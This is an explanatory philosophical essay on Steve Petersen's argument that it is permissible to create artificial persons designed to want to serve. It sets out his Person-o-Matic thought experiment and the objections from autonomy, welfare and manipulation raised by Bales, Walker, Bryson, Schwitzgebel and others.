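# Steve Petersen's Defense of Designing Artificial People to Want to Serve

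## What Petersen defends and what he rules out

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen of Niagara University argued that it is permissible to build creatures about as intelligent as ourselves who are designed to want to do tasks we find unpleasant. Many people's first reaction is that this would be slavery again, and Petersen reported that everything he could find on the subject agreed with them. Robots have been associated with forced labor since the word "robot" first appeared in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, where it echoes the Czech *robota* (drudgery, forced labor) and the manufactured workers eventually rebel.

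Petersen has made his case three times. In the 2007 article, he mostly responds to the objection that if we may engineer eager robot servants, we may engineer eager human ones too. He looks in Kantian, Aristotelian and utilitarian ethics for an explanation of what is wrong with the human case that would also condemn the robot case. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he builds the positive argument, using an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order in metal or flesh. In *Is it good for them too?* (2017), a chapter on sex robots, he considers only whether such a robot is itself wronged by being what it is. He leaves aside the effects on its human partners and on society, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still think nobody should build such a robot.

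### People who are not human

The argument depends on a distinction, which philosophers trace to John Locke, between being human, which is a matter of biology, and being a person, which means having full moral standing, whatever one's species or material. Petersen's example is ET, the film alien, who shares none of our DNA and would matter morally as much as we do. On this view personhood comes from the way a thing is organized, so a robot with the relevant organization would be a person too. Petersen uses "artificial person" for any made being, of metal or flesh, with the same moral standing as a human adult. He does not think the machines that existed when he wrote qualified, and he compares the sex robots of that time to toasters.

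Petersen holds that an artifact could be a person in every relevant sense and serve us as we intended without thereby being wronged. He grants that this looks implausible at first, but he thinks it is possible because artificial people could have built-in desires very different from ours. Humans find the smell of hydrogen sulfide disgusting and the taste of glucose pleasant, but nothing about the molecules themselves requires this. A being who took deep satisfaction in a well-run sewage plant would seem strange to us, but it would not be confused about anything.

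### The views he argues against

Other writers avoid the combination by giving up one of its parts. In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Steve Torrance sets out what he calls the Organic view, which gives up personhood for humanoid robots based on current computational technologies. On this view, such robots could not be full moral agents, or matter morally for their own sake, because they lack properties of living organisms that sentience requires. Petersen lists Torrance among those who think robots could never be ethical subjects, but Torrance limits the claim to current technologies and says the view may not be correct.

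Petersen puts the roboticist Joanna Bryson in the same group, though she fits it less well. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson uses "slaves" to mean servants you own, not people you own. Her position is largely about what to build. She argues that robot makers have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. If a robot's memory is backed up off-site and its body is mass-produced, she says, nobody need hesitate over whether to save it or a human from a burning building. She adds that it would be wrong to build robots we owe personhood to. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she reaches the same conclusion from a general account of what ethical systems are for.

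In a 2016 update to her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson argues that we should not manufacture moral subjects, because we should not own them and, as a matter of political and economic reality, we will own whatever we manufacture. She and Petersen agree on more than their titles suggest, since both think it wrong to own a person. They disagree about whether making a person has to end in owning one, which is partly a prediction about law and markets.

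As Petersen presents him, David Levy, in *The Ethical Treatment of Artificially Conscious Robots* (2009), thinks that robots lack the sentience needed to matter in their own right, but that we should treat them well because treating them badly would teach people that they may treat humans badly. Kant said much the same about cruelty to dogs. Petersen replies that artificial people deserve good treatment because they are people, and that letting people do what they want is not ordinarily a way of mistreating them. He also considers a version of the worry that applies to his own case, that living with artificial people who cheerfully do laundry might lead us to expect the same of everybody. He thinks this is unlikely, since we know that some people like haggis without concluding that everyone does, and he proposes introducing artificial people slowly, with a strong education program. In his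 2007 article, he had added that a laundry robot might look like a large laundry bin, which would not tempt anyone to generalize to humans.

These replies vary in strength. The reply about the bin doesn't help with nannies or sex robots, which people would presumably want to look human. Petersen himself says that humanity has been stupid on this scale before. He falls back on the claim that people's mistakes are no objection to the position in principle. That is fair, but it leaves Levy's practical worry largely unanswered.

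The remaining view is Mark Walker's, in his essay *Mary Poppins 3000s of the World Unite* (2006). Walker imagines a robot nanny that is satisfied only when it is looking after your children. Once activated, it hurries to your house and begs to look after them. Walker agrees with Petersen that such a robot could matter morally, and concludes that it would be a happy slave, deprived of its autonomy. Petersen uses the same example to argue that a life designed for service need not be drudgery, since plenty of human nannies have found the work fulfilling.

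### The limits of the thesis

Petersen defends what he calls "engineered robot servitude", which he defines as building and employing non-human persons who desire, by design, to do tasks that humans find unpleasant or inconvenient. Since the 2012 chapter also covers artificial people made of flesh, this report uses the broader term *engineered servitude* for both. The tasks are unpleasant to humans, not to the servants, and Petersen says he is not defending any servitude that requires the servant to dislike the work. He also sets aside robots that could pursue many different ends and happen to choose helping humans, as some humans choose to help whales. He calls this a Robot Volunteer Corps and thinks it needs no argument.

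Petersen rules out forced work. In 2007 he held that slavery requires working against one's will, and that it is plausibly wrong to enslave a creature of any degree of intelligence. A robot that wants to do the laundry is not working against its will, so by this test it is not a slave.

By 2017 Petersen no longer relies on that test alone. He quotes an 1848 piece from Frederick Douglass's paper *The North Star*, which held that if slaves really were contented, this would be a further reason to condemn slavery. He allows that a robot could be both happy and a slave, and ownership is enough to make it one. Whoever owns a robot in a legally robust sense has rights of access and use, so the robot lacks autonomy. He concludes that the law should forbid owning robots that are persons. In 2007 he had said only that he was "strongly inclined" to think that nobody can own a person. The later position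 is better because a test based only on the servant's will would permit owning any robot that never objected.

Petersen also rules out giving an existing person, whatever they are made of, servile desires that they would have rejected beforehand, which he regards as uncontroversially wrong. His servants must have their desires from the moment they come into existence. One can simply stipulate this for an imaginary machine, but it may be harder to arrange in practice. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, notes that AI systems produced by machine learning might undergo a kind of brainwashing if training changes desires they already have. Whether Petersen's condition is met would then depend on when during training there is first somebody to brainwash, and he does not say how to tell.

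Petersen also holds that a robot that changes its mind must be free to leave. He thinks the ability to reflect on one's desires, and to reject them, is plausibly part of being a person. If the engineers did their job, a laundry robot would find it about as hard to give up laundry as we would find it to give up food or sex. But Gandhi fasted and priests stay celibate, and a robot might likewise decide to renounce laundry for a more ascetic life. Forcing it to continue would be what Petersen calls robot slavery.

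Petersen says we would also have duties to the robots that stay. If nudity came into fashion and a laundry robot ran out of laundry, we would be obliged to help by supplying some unnecessarily dirty clothes. In the 2007 article, he compares switching the robot off at that point to human euthanasia. He also rules out designing robots with a strong desire to kill or inflict pain, a craving for tasks that are dangerous to the robot itself, or any design that predictably leads to misery. For example, it would be bad for a robot to be designed to feel acute pain whenever it goes without sex for too long.

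### Paying for a robot that nobody owns

Somebody has to pay to make the robots, and if Bryson is right, whoever pays will own them. In 2007, Petersen suggested that people could commission robots, though he called this a hunch. Paying to have one made would give you no more of a property right in it than paying an obstetrician gives you in a baby. The 2017 chapter makes the same point with hospital delivery rooms, where people already spend a great deal to bring humans into the world without expecting to own them.

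The comparison shows that the arrangement is coherent. It is less clear that anyone would pay for it, because the customer for a laundry robot, unlike a parent, is buying labor. The customer gets no enforceable claim, only a well-founded expectation that the robot will want to stay. Petersen sees that this works best when the robot is attached to the person who commissioned it. But elsewhere in the chapter he calls it "at least a bit shady" to design a robot who desires only one person's company and could never be happy with another. So commissioning makes the most commercial sense in a case close to one he is uneasy about.

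Petersen also proposes that the robot might owe the cost of its own creation, plus a reasonable profit for the manufacturer. He knows that indentured servitude can turn into ownership, so he asks for the protections human debtors have, including a reasonable chance to pay off the debt and the option of bankruptcy. But the robot would need an income to repay anything, and the 2007 article began from the idea of unpaid labor. The robot would also come into existence already owing money, whereas a human debtor has normally agreed to borrow. Bankruptcy protection limits the harm this can do but does not explain why the debt is fair.

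### Whether a designed desire is the robot's own

Petersen's argument assumes that a desire can belong to the one who has it even if somebody else put it there. His favorite evidence is the Labrador, which breeders selected to enjoy fetching because fetching was useful to humans. Anyone who has spent time with a Labrador can see that the dog itself wants to fetch, and satisfying that desire is part of what makes its life go well. Petersen thinks that having a retriever fetch doesn't wrong it, and that preventing it from fetching would come closer to doing so.

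Petersen then imagines that the dog is much more intelligent but has the same desires, so it becomes far more resourceful about fetching. He says it is not obvious that letting this dog fetch would be wrong, and that we are tempted to think so because we imagine a bored and humiliated human in its place. The example works only if a being can be as intelligent as a person and still care about things that don't interest persons like us. Here he relies on an account of intelligence that he says was gaining ground among philosophers of mind, on which being intelligent is roughly a matter of adapting well in pursuit of one's goals, whatever they are. A robot might find the human taste for tea as baffling as we would find a passion for clean laundry.

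Torrance's Organic view challenges the basis of this, and Petersen responds by distinguishing three possible meanings of "organic". If it means carbon-based, then a person grown from custom-built DNA qualifies, as Torrance acknowledges. If it means self-organizing and self-maintaining, some metal machines already qualify to a small degree. A Roomba robot vacuum, for example, avoids stairs and seeks out its power source. Petersen suspects that the real issue is a third meaning, which concerns purpose. The argument would be that a thing made for someone else's ends has no ends of its own, and that only ends of its own could give it moral worth.

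He agrees that a subject of moral value must have a function for itself, but he thinks it can get one from another intelligence's design. Otherwise, if it turned out that God had designed us, it would follow that humans had never been people, and it would be very odd for our moral standing to depend on that. This is a good argument against the claim that design rules out having ends of one's own. But Petersen, who calls teleology "a notorious can of worms", does not explain how a designer's purpose becomes the creature's own.

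Bales, a critic of Petersen, nonetheless doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had made him. He also agrees with Petersen that force and ownership are not the central issue, since a willing servant would keep serving without either. He defines a willing servant as a being created to serve that desires to serve and has no contrary desire. Bales denies that Labradors fit this definition. They have many desires unrelated to us, and they often still want to fetch when we no longer want things fetched. They are also much less sophisticated than we are, so respecting a dog's agency plausibly takes less than respecting a person's. As for the cleverer retriever, he would rather reason about humans, whom we know, than extend his judgment to an invented animal.

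The point about sophistication seems right, so the example of the ordinary Labrador cannot settle the question by itself. The example of the cleverer Labrador was supposed to address this, but Bales mostly declines to consider it. His point about independent desires applies more strongly to some of Petersen's cases than to others. Bales is mainly thinking of a servant that wants to vacuum *because* a human wants the room vacuumed. The laundry robot, like the dog, has desires that don't depend on ours. It would still want to do laundry if people stopped wearing clothes, which is why we would owe it dirty laundry. Walker's nanny is harder to classify. Wanting Jack and Jill to be well looked after is different from wanting whatever their parents want, but a being satisfied by nothing else has much less of a life apart from us than a Labrador does.

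## Petersen's argument, from an ordinary child to a laundry robot

The operator of the Person-o-Matic chooses what a person is made of and which appetites and aversions are built in. Petersen asks which of the machine's buttons we may press. He starts with one that is hard to object to, then argues that pressing each later button is no worse than pressing the one before.

1. *An ordinary child.* You give the machine your DNA and a willing partner's, and much later it delivers the kind of baby you might have had anyway. The method is not far from in vitro fertilization followed by surrogacy. People may call it unnatural, but Petersen thinks this mostly means that it is new enough to make us uncomfortable. A neighboring button makes a robot whose interests are like ours, apart from a few that depend on its material, such as a taste for pure hydrogen instead of carbohydrates. Unless the metal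 or the hydrogen matters morally, pressing this button is no worse than having a child.
2. *An enhanced person.* This person is immune to the lure of tobacco and takes unusual pleasure in sculpture or mathematics. Parents and teachers already work hard to encourage such tastes. Someone might complain that building them in takes away the person's freedom. Petersen asks us to suppose that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, produced humans born with the same tastes. It would be odd to call them less free than we are. The Person-o-Matic could copy one of them molecule for molecule, and he thinks the copy must be as free as the original.
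3. *A benevolent person.* This person likes nothing more than making other people happy. Natural selection might have produced people like this too, so the duplicate argument applies again. Petersen remarks that it sounds like a pretty good world to be born into.
4. *A launderer.* The last buttons make people who want the happiness of humans in particular, or of your children, or who delight in clean laundry or efficient sewers. Petersen argues that the content of a built-in desire makes no difference to how freely someone acts on it. If the sculptor is free, then a launderer with an equally strong desire is equally free.

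Petersen thinks servitude appears in this series of cases well before the laundry robot. Someone designed to have a strong desire to cure cancer is arguably already our willing servant, and few people would say we had wronged her.

### The step to laundry

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, condenses the argument to three premises: it is not wrong for people to have their deepest desires satisfied, an artificial person's deepest desire could be to serve us, and we could give it the chance to do so. The conclusion is that creating such a person is not wrong, other things being equal. Danaher finds the argument "somewhat appealing" but isn't ready to endorse it. The first premise covers only satisfying a desire that somebody already has, so Petersen needs the Person-o-Matic to reach a conclusion about giving somebody that desire.

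The last step is the weakest. We call the enhanced person's tastes enhancements because they are at least arguably good for the person who has them, but nobody chooses a passion for laundry because it would be good for its owner. Petersen concedes something similar in 2017, saying that an unusually powerful desire for sex is not obviously an enhancement and that he would almost surely not choose it for his own children.

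The duplicate argument doesn't settle whether it is wrong to make a person who wants to do laundry. A manufactured launderer may be exactly as free as an imagined duplicate produced by evolution, but the act of making the launderer could still be wrong. Similarly, two babies could be exactly alike even though the parents of one had planned all along to sell it. History-based theories of autonomy also deny that the duplicates must be equally free, because on these theories it matters how people came by their desires.

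Bales objects to an earlier step. He thinks even the benevolent person would have impaired autonomy, and that there is something wrong with creating beings to be "mere hammers in the hands of morality". So his objection doesn't depend on laundry being trivial. Readers who accept the benevolent person but not the launderer are probably worried instead about how good a launderer's life could be.

### Eager human servants

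In his 2007 article, Petersen answers critics who have in mind eager human servants like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state breeds and conditions to embrace menial work. Petersen sympathizes with the intuition that engineering such people is wrong but finds it surprisingly hard to justify. He argues that each of the main ethical theories either fails to explain why the human case is wrong or gives a reason that does not apply to robots.

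Petersen presents Kantians with a dilemma. If an engineered launderer is capable of autonomy, we respect its autonomy by letting it pursue a harmless end like laundry. If it isn't, we can't wrong it, just as we can't wrong a washing machine.

Aristotelians have a better explanation of the human case. They can say that humans are meant to live a certain way, and that engineering people to live otherwise takes them away from their own well-being. But robots aren't meant to live in any particular way until somebody designs them, so on this view a laundry robot flourishes by doing laundry. One could also appeal to the interests of parents, who may be worse off if their child does not turn out as they hoped. But a robot has no parents, and neither would a human grown in a vat.

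Utilitarians can object that engineered servants lead less fulfilling lives. Petersen thinks this is what really bothers people, whichever moral theory they start from. The objection applies to humans and robots alike, so he has to answer it directly.

The Deltas are a poor test of Petersen's argument. As Bales recounts, the babies in the novel see flowers and then receive electric shocks so that they will grow up hating nature. Petersen would condemn that too, because it changes the desires of somebody who already exists. Bales grants that the example mixes several wrongs, but thinks one of them is plausibly that the Deltas are created and molded as servants.

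By 2017, Petersen no longer looks for a difference between the two cases. He imagines a firm that grows humans designed for sex work in artificial uteruses, and says that he basically bites the bullet. The Person-o-Matic had already committed him to this, since it makes launderers out of flesh as readily as out of metal. This makes his position more consistent but easier to attack. Someone who is more certain that engineering eager human servants is wrong than that every step of the argument is right can conclude that one of the steps is mistaken.

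### Whether the launderer's life is good enough

John Stuart Mill distinguished the higher pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination from the lower pleasures of mere sensation, and held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The launderer looks like a satisfied fool. Petersen asks what makes a pleasure higher. If any strong built-in reward counts as mere sensation, a person designed with Socrates' taste for philosophy would be a satisfied fool too. Mill's test is what the majority of people who have experienced both pleasures prefer. A launderer might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry, and Petersen points out that the majority's preference would then depend on how many launderers the machine made.

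These replies work against Mill's test, but the objection doesn't depend on that test. On an objective list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Petersen allows that Scrooge might get all the money he desires and still not live well, and that every person might need some intellectual engagement. He answers that designers could build this into the job, for example by making sex robots that write erotic poetry and do rigorous research on human sexuality. Intellectual engagement is harder to build into laundry, though in 2012 he had suggested that launderers might have their fill of washing and then turn to Shakespeare or Mahler for a while. On the podcast *Conspicuous Cognition*, Williams and Shevlin discuss whether constraining a mind's preferences limits how happy it can be. If it does, the launderer might also be less happy than it could have been,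 and its happiness had seemed the strongest part of the case for its life.

Even if the launderer's life is worse than a sculptor's, Petersen asks who is wronged when we press the button that makes the launderer. The launderer did not exist earlier to want something else, and if we had made a sculptor instead, that would have been a different person. This is the nonidentity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. Petersen rejects the objection that the same robot body could have run either program, so this robot has missed out on sculpture. If the robot were its body, he argues, we would also harm it by taking the body apart before anyone had programmed it, which he considers absurd.

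Some numbers make the choices clearer. They are purely illustrative, and any life above zero is worth living.

| Buttons pressed | Sculptor's well-being | Launderer's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sculptor only | 100 | does not exist | 100 |
| Launderer only | does not exist | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 160 |

If you can press only one button, choosing the launderer over the sculptor produces 40 fewer units of well-being but leaves nobody worse off than they would have been. Petersen accepts that this choice may still be wrong, because an act can be wrong simply by producing less well-being than the alternatives. But if the sculptor will exist regardless, making the launderer as well adds 60 units and takes nothing from anyone. Petersen thinks a robot manufacturer would normally face this second choice. If it were wrong to add a life that is good but not the best possible, he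 says, we should prevent animals from being born as far as we can and let only people whose children would have the very best lives become parents. It would also follow that humans should stop reproducing altogether if the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours.

Those consequences are hard to accept, but it isn't always clear whether someone is adding a life or replacing one. A firm that can build a launderer could usually build somebody else with the same parts. And if launderers can be made to enjoy Mahler, a designer who leaves out that ability to save a little money seems to be choosing a worse life over a better one.

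Petersen acknowledges a further difficulty. The claim that we may add merely good lives is the most controversial step toward what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the conclusion that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If we start with ten billion sculptors at 100, adding ten billion launderers at 60 seems to make things no worse. Moving everyone to 85 then looks like an improvement, because the total rises from 1,600 billion to 1,700 billion and nobody is worse off than anybody else. These two steps take us from ten billion people at 100 to twenty billion at 85, and if we keep repeating them we end up with a vast number of people at 1.

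Parfit found this hard to accept, and Petersen says that what stumps Parfit generally stumps him. But Petersen may be conceding more than he has to, because the reasoning depends on the claim that adding launderers makes the world no worse, and he only has to show that adding them is permissible. People are permitted to do many things that leave the world somewhat worse than it might have been, and having children may be one of them.

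### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Mark Walker, who invented the robot nanny, thinks it is "somewhat desperate" to defend creating the nanny by saying that the nanny would rather exist than not. He argues that if you had to choose between one punch in the face and two, you would choose one, but you would first want to be sure that you couldn't avoid both. Petersen replies that the comparison is unfair, because Walker grants that the robot's life is worth living. He says the robot's case is more like being offered one kiss when you might have had two, and that it would be especially foolish to refuse a kiss because somebody else might have had two. Petersen is right about the robot's interests, but his analogy doesn't address Walker's complaint that the robot would be a slave.

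Bales argues against Petersen using Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who decide to have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child's life will be better than no life at all, and the couple were not otherwise planning to have children, so this child does not take the place of another. Kavka and Bales both judge that the couple would be wrong to do this. Petersen discusses a similar case, in which the miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise, she would never have married the king and had that child. Petersen admits that it is counterintuitive to conclude that she did nothing wrong.

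Kavka's example shows that creating someone can be wrong even if their life would be worth living. It does not show that creating the launderer is wrong, because Kavka's child will be owned and forced to work, and Petersen forbids both.

Bales also gives a more everyday example, in which a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something he considers healthier while she is in the restroom. She may end up no worse off, but he has still wronged her by interfering with a decision that was hers. So an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. Petersen had already agreed with this, but he had in mind acts that produce too little well-being, while the husband's act is wrong even if it produces more well-being.

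Unlike the wife, who had already ordered, the launderer never had a choice that anyone could override. Bales uses an account by Doran Smolkin to explain how creating somebody can wrong them. Roughly, Smolkin holds that we wrong people by creating them if this gives them a life that lacks some of the central goods needed for flourishing, and he suggests that autonomy is one of these goods. A life could then score 60 and still be one that its creators had no right to produce, because a life with a high total can lack something essential. Smolkin is concerned with what humans typically need, and Bales extends the account to any complex agent that matters morally. Even on the extended account, creating Petersen's launderer wrongs him only if he lacks autonomy.

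### Effects on the people served

Petersen replies to Levy that people can tell those who love laundry from those who don't. He also suggests, more hopefully, that children who grow up around artificial people might learn how many different ends a person can have, and come to respect more of them than they would among humans alone. He dismisses the idea that leisure will spoil us. If hard labor is good for its own sake, he says, we should be washing our clothes in a stream and beating them with rocks.

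*We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, revives the worry without treating robots as persons. The essay rejects any comparison between a human slave and a robot tool, but it does compare their owners, arguing that commanding lifelike AI morally harms the people who do it. It suggests that people who can pay for a lover, a servant and a confidant may see little reason to put up with less compliant human beings.

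Petersen's reply to Levy does not help here, because a man may know that his neighbors have wishes of their own and avoid them for that reason. The essay cites a forecast that the market for sexual technology will grow from $37 billion in 2023 to $144 billion in 2032. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how the products affect the people who buy them.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, argues that designing a class of delighted servants would be ethically equivalent to creating a master race and a race of self-abnegating slaves. This objection doesn't depend on anyone becoming callous, so an education program would not fix the problem. Petersen can answer that his servants, unlike slaves, would have no owners. But servants whom nobody owns, and who would almost never think of leaving, could still rank below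 everyone else.

### How far to trust the feeling that something is wrong

Petersen is not sure that even the buttons he defends are permissible to press. He sometimes has a persistent feeling that something about them is "ethically fishy". The feeling may be like the fear of walking on a transparent bridge one knows is safe, or it may be the beginning of a better objection. Until somebody states that objection, he gives the feeling little weight, because gut reactions have often been wrong, especially toward people who differ from us in skin color, religion or sexual orientation. In 2017 he adds that not long ago many people had gut reactions against same-sex and mixed-race marriages.

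Petersen is also wary of his own reasoning. In 2007, he warned that we would have a great incentive to justify robot servitude, and that decent intellects once thought they had good reasons for human slavery. If the controversy persisted, he said, we should err on the ethically safe side, with a wide margin for error. He later explained that if he is right and we hold back, we miss out on many happy robots and happy customers, but if he is wrong and we go ahead, we may create a new race of slaves. The controversy has persisted, so by Petersen's own advice, nobody should create the launderer yet. Bales and Schwitzgebel argue carefully against his conclusion. Williams is sympathetic to designing AI that loves being our servant, and Shevlin is much less so.

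Bales answers that judgments about servitude need not be gut reactions, since people can reflect on them and refine them. He adds that instinctive sympathy has helped to drive many desirable moral revolutions. This seems a good reply to Petersen's examples. The people who recoiled from mixed-race marriages were hostile to outsiders, whereas those who recoil from the laundry robot are worried on the robot's behalf. That hostile reactions have often been wrong is not much evidence against sympathetic ones. But sympathy can go wrong if we are picturing a bored human in the robot's place. Bales acknowledges that he may be anthropomorphizing, but he doubts it because he thinks sophisticated agency calls for respect whether or not the agent is human.

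## Objections from autonomy, Kantian respect and manipulation

Walker accuses the makers of his robot nanny of paternalism, because they have taken away its ability to "decide and execute a life plan of its own choosing". He does not claim that the nanny suffers. Petersen answers that nobody chooses the desires they start life with. Humans are born wanting food and still count as free because they can reflect on that desire and refuse to act on it, as Gandhi did, so a nanny that can do the same is as free as we are.

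Petersen thinks this is hard to accept because we struggle to imagine anyone wanting such a life unless somebody first forced them away from more natural desires, and because the nanny's desires obviously benefit us.

The comparison with Gandhi shows that a very strong desire need not make someone unfree. But hunger determines little of how a person lives. Gandhi still had to decide whether to study law, where to live and what to fight for. The nanny's built-in desire determines its occupation, its household and whose children it will care for. Walker could accept that this desire is no stronger than hunger and still object that it determines far more of the nanny's life. How much of a life plan the nanny can still choose depends on what else it cares about, and Walker describes a nanny that nothing else satisfies.

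### What the Kantian dilemma leaves out

Petersen presents Kantians with a dilemma: if an artificial launderer is autonomous, we respect its autonomy by letting it do laundry, and if it can't be autonomous, we can no more wrong it than we can wrong a washing machine. The second case does little to support his thesis, because he is defending the creation of persons, who can reflect on their desires. He therefore needs the claim that respecting an autonomous launderer requires only letting it do laundry.

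The dilemma omits people who are capable of autonomy but whose autonomy somebody has impaired. Suppose a man has spent years training his wife to want only what he wants. She is still a person, and respecting her may now mean letting her do as she wishes, but that does not excuse what he did. Similarly, we might be right to let a launderer wash clothes and still have been wrong to make it. Bales says explicitly that he is asking about creating servants, not about how to treat existing ones.

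Petersen considers the objection that autonomy comes in degrees, so that a life devoted to laundry would be less autonomous than one spent on a wide range of ends such as wisdom or friendship. He thinks this is the best objection Kantians have, but he treats it as equivalent to the utilitarian worry that the launderer's life is less fulfilling. He answers that worry by arguing that we may create good lives that are not the best possible. This answer works if having less autonomy only makes a life less good, but the husband's treatment of his wife suggests that impairing someone's autonomy can wrong them even when their life goes well.

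### Using someone as a mere means

Kant forbade using someone as a mere means, that is, for another's ends without regard for their own. This still allows people to use one another, as when a shopkeeper serves his customers' ends while pursuing his own. Petersen admits to using his readers to pursue philosophical glory and tenure, while they use him to learn something or to win glory by proving him wrong. He thinks the launderer's case is similar, since the launderer gets to do laundry and we get clean clothes. The launderer's end must also be permissible, so a Kantian can still condemn a military project to build creatures that want to kill.

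But the shopkeeper had his own ends before any customer walked in, whereas the launderer's makers chose its ends to suit themselves. Makers who can choose a person's ends can make sure those ends never conflict with their own, so the lack of conflict is poor evidence that the makers have any regard for that person.

Petersen has a better reply, based on his own restrictions. Someone who treats a person as a mere means stops caring when that person is no longer useful. Petersen's customers must let the launderer leave, and they must find it more laundry if it runs out. People who accept these duties have some regard for the launderer's ends, even if they also chose those ends.

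In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) imagines a farming couple who have a son, Ronald, only so that he will work on the farm and eventually inherit it. They raise him to be obedient, but would grudgingly let him go if he chose another career. Chomanski allows that the couple may be acting immorally, but he doubts that they deny Ronald's moral status, because they do not treat him as just another tractor or sheepdog. This seems right, and Petersen can likewise say that the launderer's makers do not treat it as a washing machine. One can still object that the makers chose its desires for their own convenience.

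### Bales's argument

Bales develops this objection in a paper against creating willing servants, which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists as forthcoming in *Philosophical Quarterly*. He defines autonomy as governing oneself rather than having one's desires and actions imposed from outside. He makes two assumptions about what autonomy depends on, then gives three reasons why creating a willing servant would impair autonomy.

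1. *Autonomy depends partly on relationships.* Bales thinks we cannot explain how slavery impairs autonomy by looking only at the slave's psychology. We also have to mention the slaveholder.
2. *Autonomy depends partly on history.* Bales takes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth works less hard but is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotizes her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. The two women now have much the same motives, but Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not.
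3. *A willing servant's desires all derive from someone else's.* Bales compares the servant with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. If her servility impairs her autonomy, Bales argues, the servant's must do so more deeply, because even she has many desires of her own.
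4. *A willing servant cannot get rid of its desires.* On Bales's reading of Mele, makers compel their creature to have a desire if they implant it so deeply that the creature is practically unable to shed it. Humans may be born with some desires like this, such as those for food and warmth, but we have many others.
5. *The makers chose the servant's desires for their own benefit.* Bales thinks this impairs autonomy whatever the desires are, because it marks someone out as subservient.

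He concludes that we have strong reasons not to create willing servants, though other considerations could outweigh them.

Bales acknowledges that his two assumptions are controversial. The second conflicts with Petersen's duplicate argument that two people who are exactly alike must be equally free. The example of Ann and Beth does not settle this disagreement, because Beth had a character of her own before the dean interfered, and Petersen also condemns changing an existing person's desires in this way. The example shows that history matters when somebody has overridden earlier desires. The launderer had no earlier desires, so Bales needs a further reason to think its history matters too.

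### Which servants the argument reaches

Bales is mainly concerned with what he calls a "mere servant", which has no desires unrelated to its service. Petersen's launderer likes laundry for its own sake and might also enjoy Mahler. Bales's three reasons therefore apply to a different kind of servant from Petersen's.

| Reason | Servant that wants whatever we want | Launderer that cares only about laundry | Launderer that also enjoys Mahler |
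|---|---|---|---|
| Its desires derive from ours | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| It cannot shed its desires | Applies | Applies if the desire is as strong as hunger | Applies to laundry, but perhaps not to enough of its life |
| Its makers chose its desires for their own benefit | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Bales acknowledges that the point about derived desires does not apply to a servant that directly wants to do laundry. The deferential wife would be a bigger problem for Petersen if her problem were something other than servility. Bales reports that Chomanski attributes it to obsessiveness, which a servant that wants to do laundry might well share. Bales disagrees, and he seems to be right. If she were equally obsessed with chess, we might worry about her, but not because she was living someone else's life.

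The argument about shedding desires is a greater threat to the launderer's autonomy. Gandhi's example doesn't help, because someone who fasts refuses to act on hunger but is still hungry. Petersen compares the launderer's desire to our desires for food and sex, which makes it sound like one the launderer is practically unable to shed.

However, Bales allows that a servant might keep its autonomy if it had a broader range of desires, many of which it could shed or had developed itself after its creation. So it matters whether the launderer's interest in Mahler is a real part of its life or only a brief break from laundry. It matters less that the launderer serves anyone, because a sculptor with one passion that she could never shed would be in the same position. Bales accepts that on Mele's account even non-servile desires of this kind would impair autonomy. Perhaps neither the launderer nor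 the sculptor is free enough, even if Petersen is right that the launderer is as free as the sculptor.

Only the reason about the makers' motives applies to every launderer, and Bales offers less support for it. He argues that an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for their agency. He says we can show this disrespect by directing someone's agency at our own desires, or by making someone who will lack self-respect because their desires derive so thoroughly from ours. Neither case describes a launderer that simply loves laundry. For the launderer, Bales is left with the more direct judgment that it is bad to have been made as somebody's tool.

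This judgment has some force, and Ronald's case supports it. Most people would think worse of his parents for having him only as a farmhand, even if he grew up to love farming. But they may have had a bad reason for becoming parents without impairing his autonomy.

### Choosing someone's desires at all

According to Bales, the philosopher Maciej Musiał argued in 2017 that intentionally selecting artificial people's desires before they exist is enough to impair their autonomy, whether or not the desires are for service. Chomanski groups him with Walker, as someone who thinks that making servants harms them by interfering with their autonomy. But if Bales describes the objection correctly, it applies to much more than servants, and would imply that it is wrong to make the sculptor or even someone immune to the lure of tobacco.

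Bales suspects that someone can be autonomous even if a maker chose their goals, provided that the maker had their flourishing in mind and left them substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. This seems more plausible than Musiał's view. If parents chose between two embryos and picked the one more likely to enjoy music, because they thought the child's life would be richer, it would be odd to say that the child was less free as a result.

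Bales's condition still counts against the usual launderer, whose makers wanted clean clothes. But a manufacturer might want to sell launderers and also take great care that each one has friends, varied interests and a good life. If caring about the launderer's flourishing is enough, Petersen could require it of manufacturers. If the commercial motive still makes creating the launderer wrong, the wrong seems to lie in the manufacturer's attitude, whatever happens to the launderer.

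### The vice of manipulativeness

Chomanski objects that the designers of such servants would show the vice of manipulativeness. He concedes that making the servants might do more good than harm. He also concedes that, on some theories of autonomy, the servants could be fully autonomous if they could reflect on their motives and change them.

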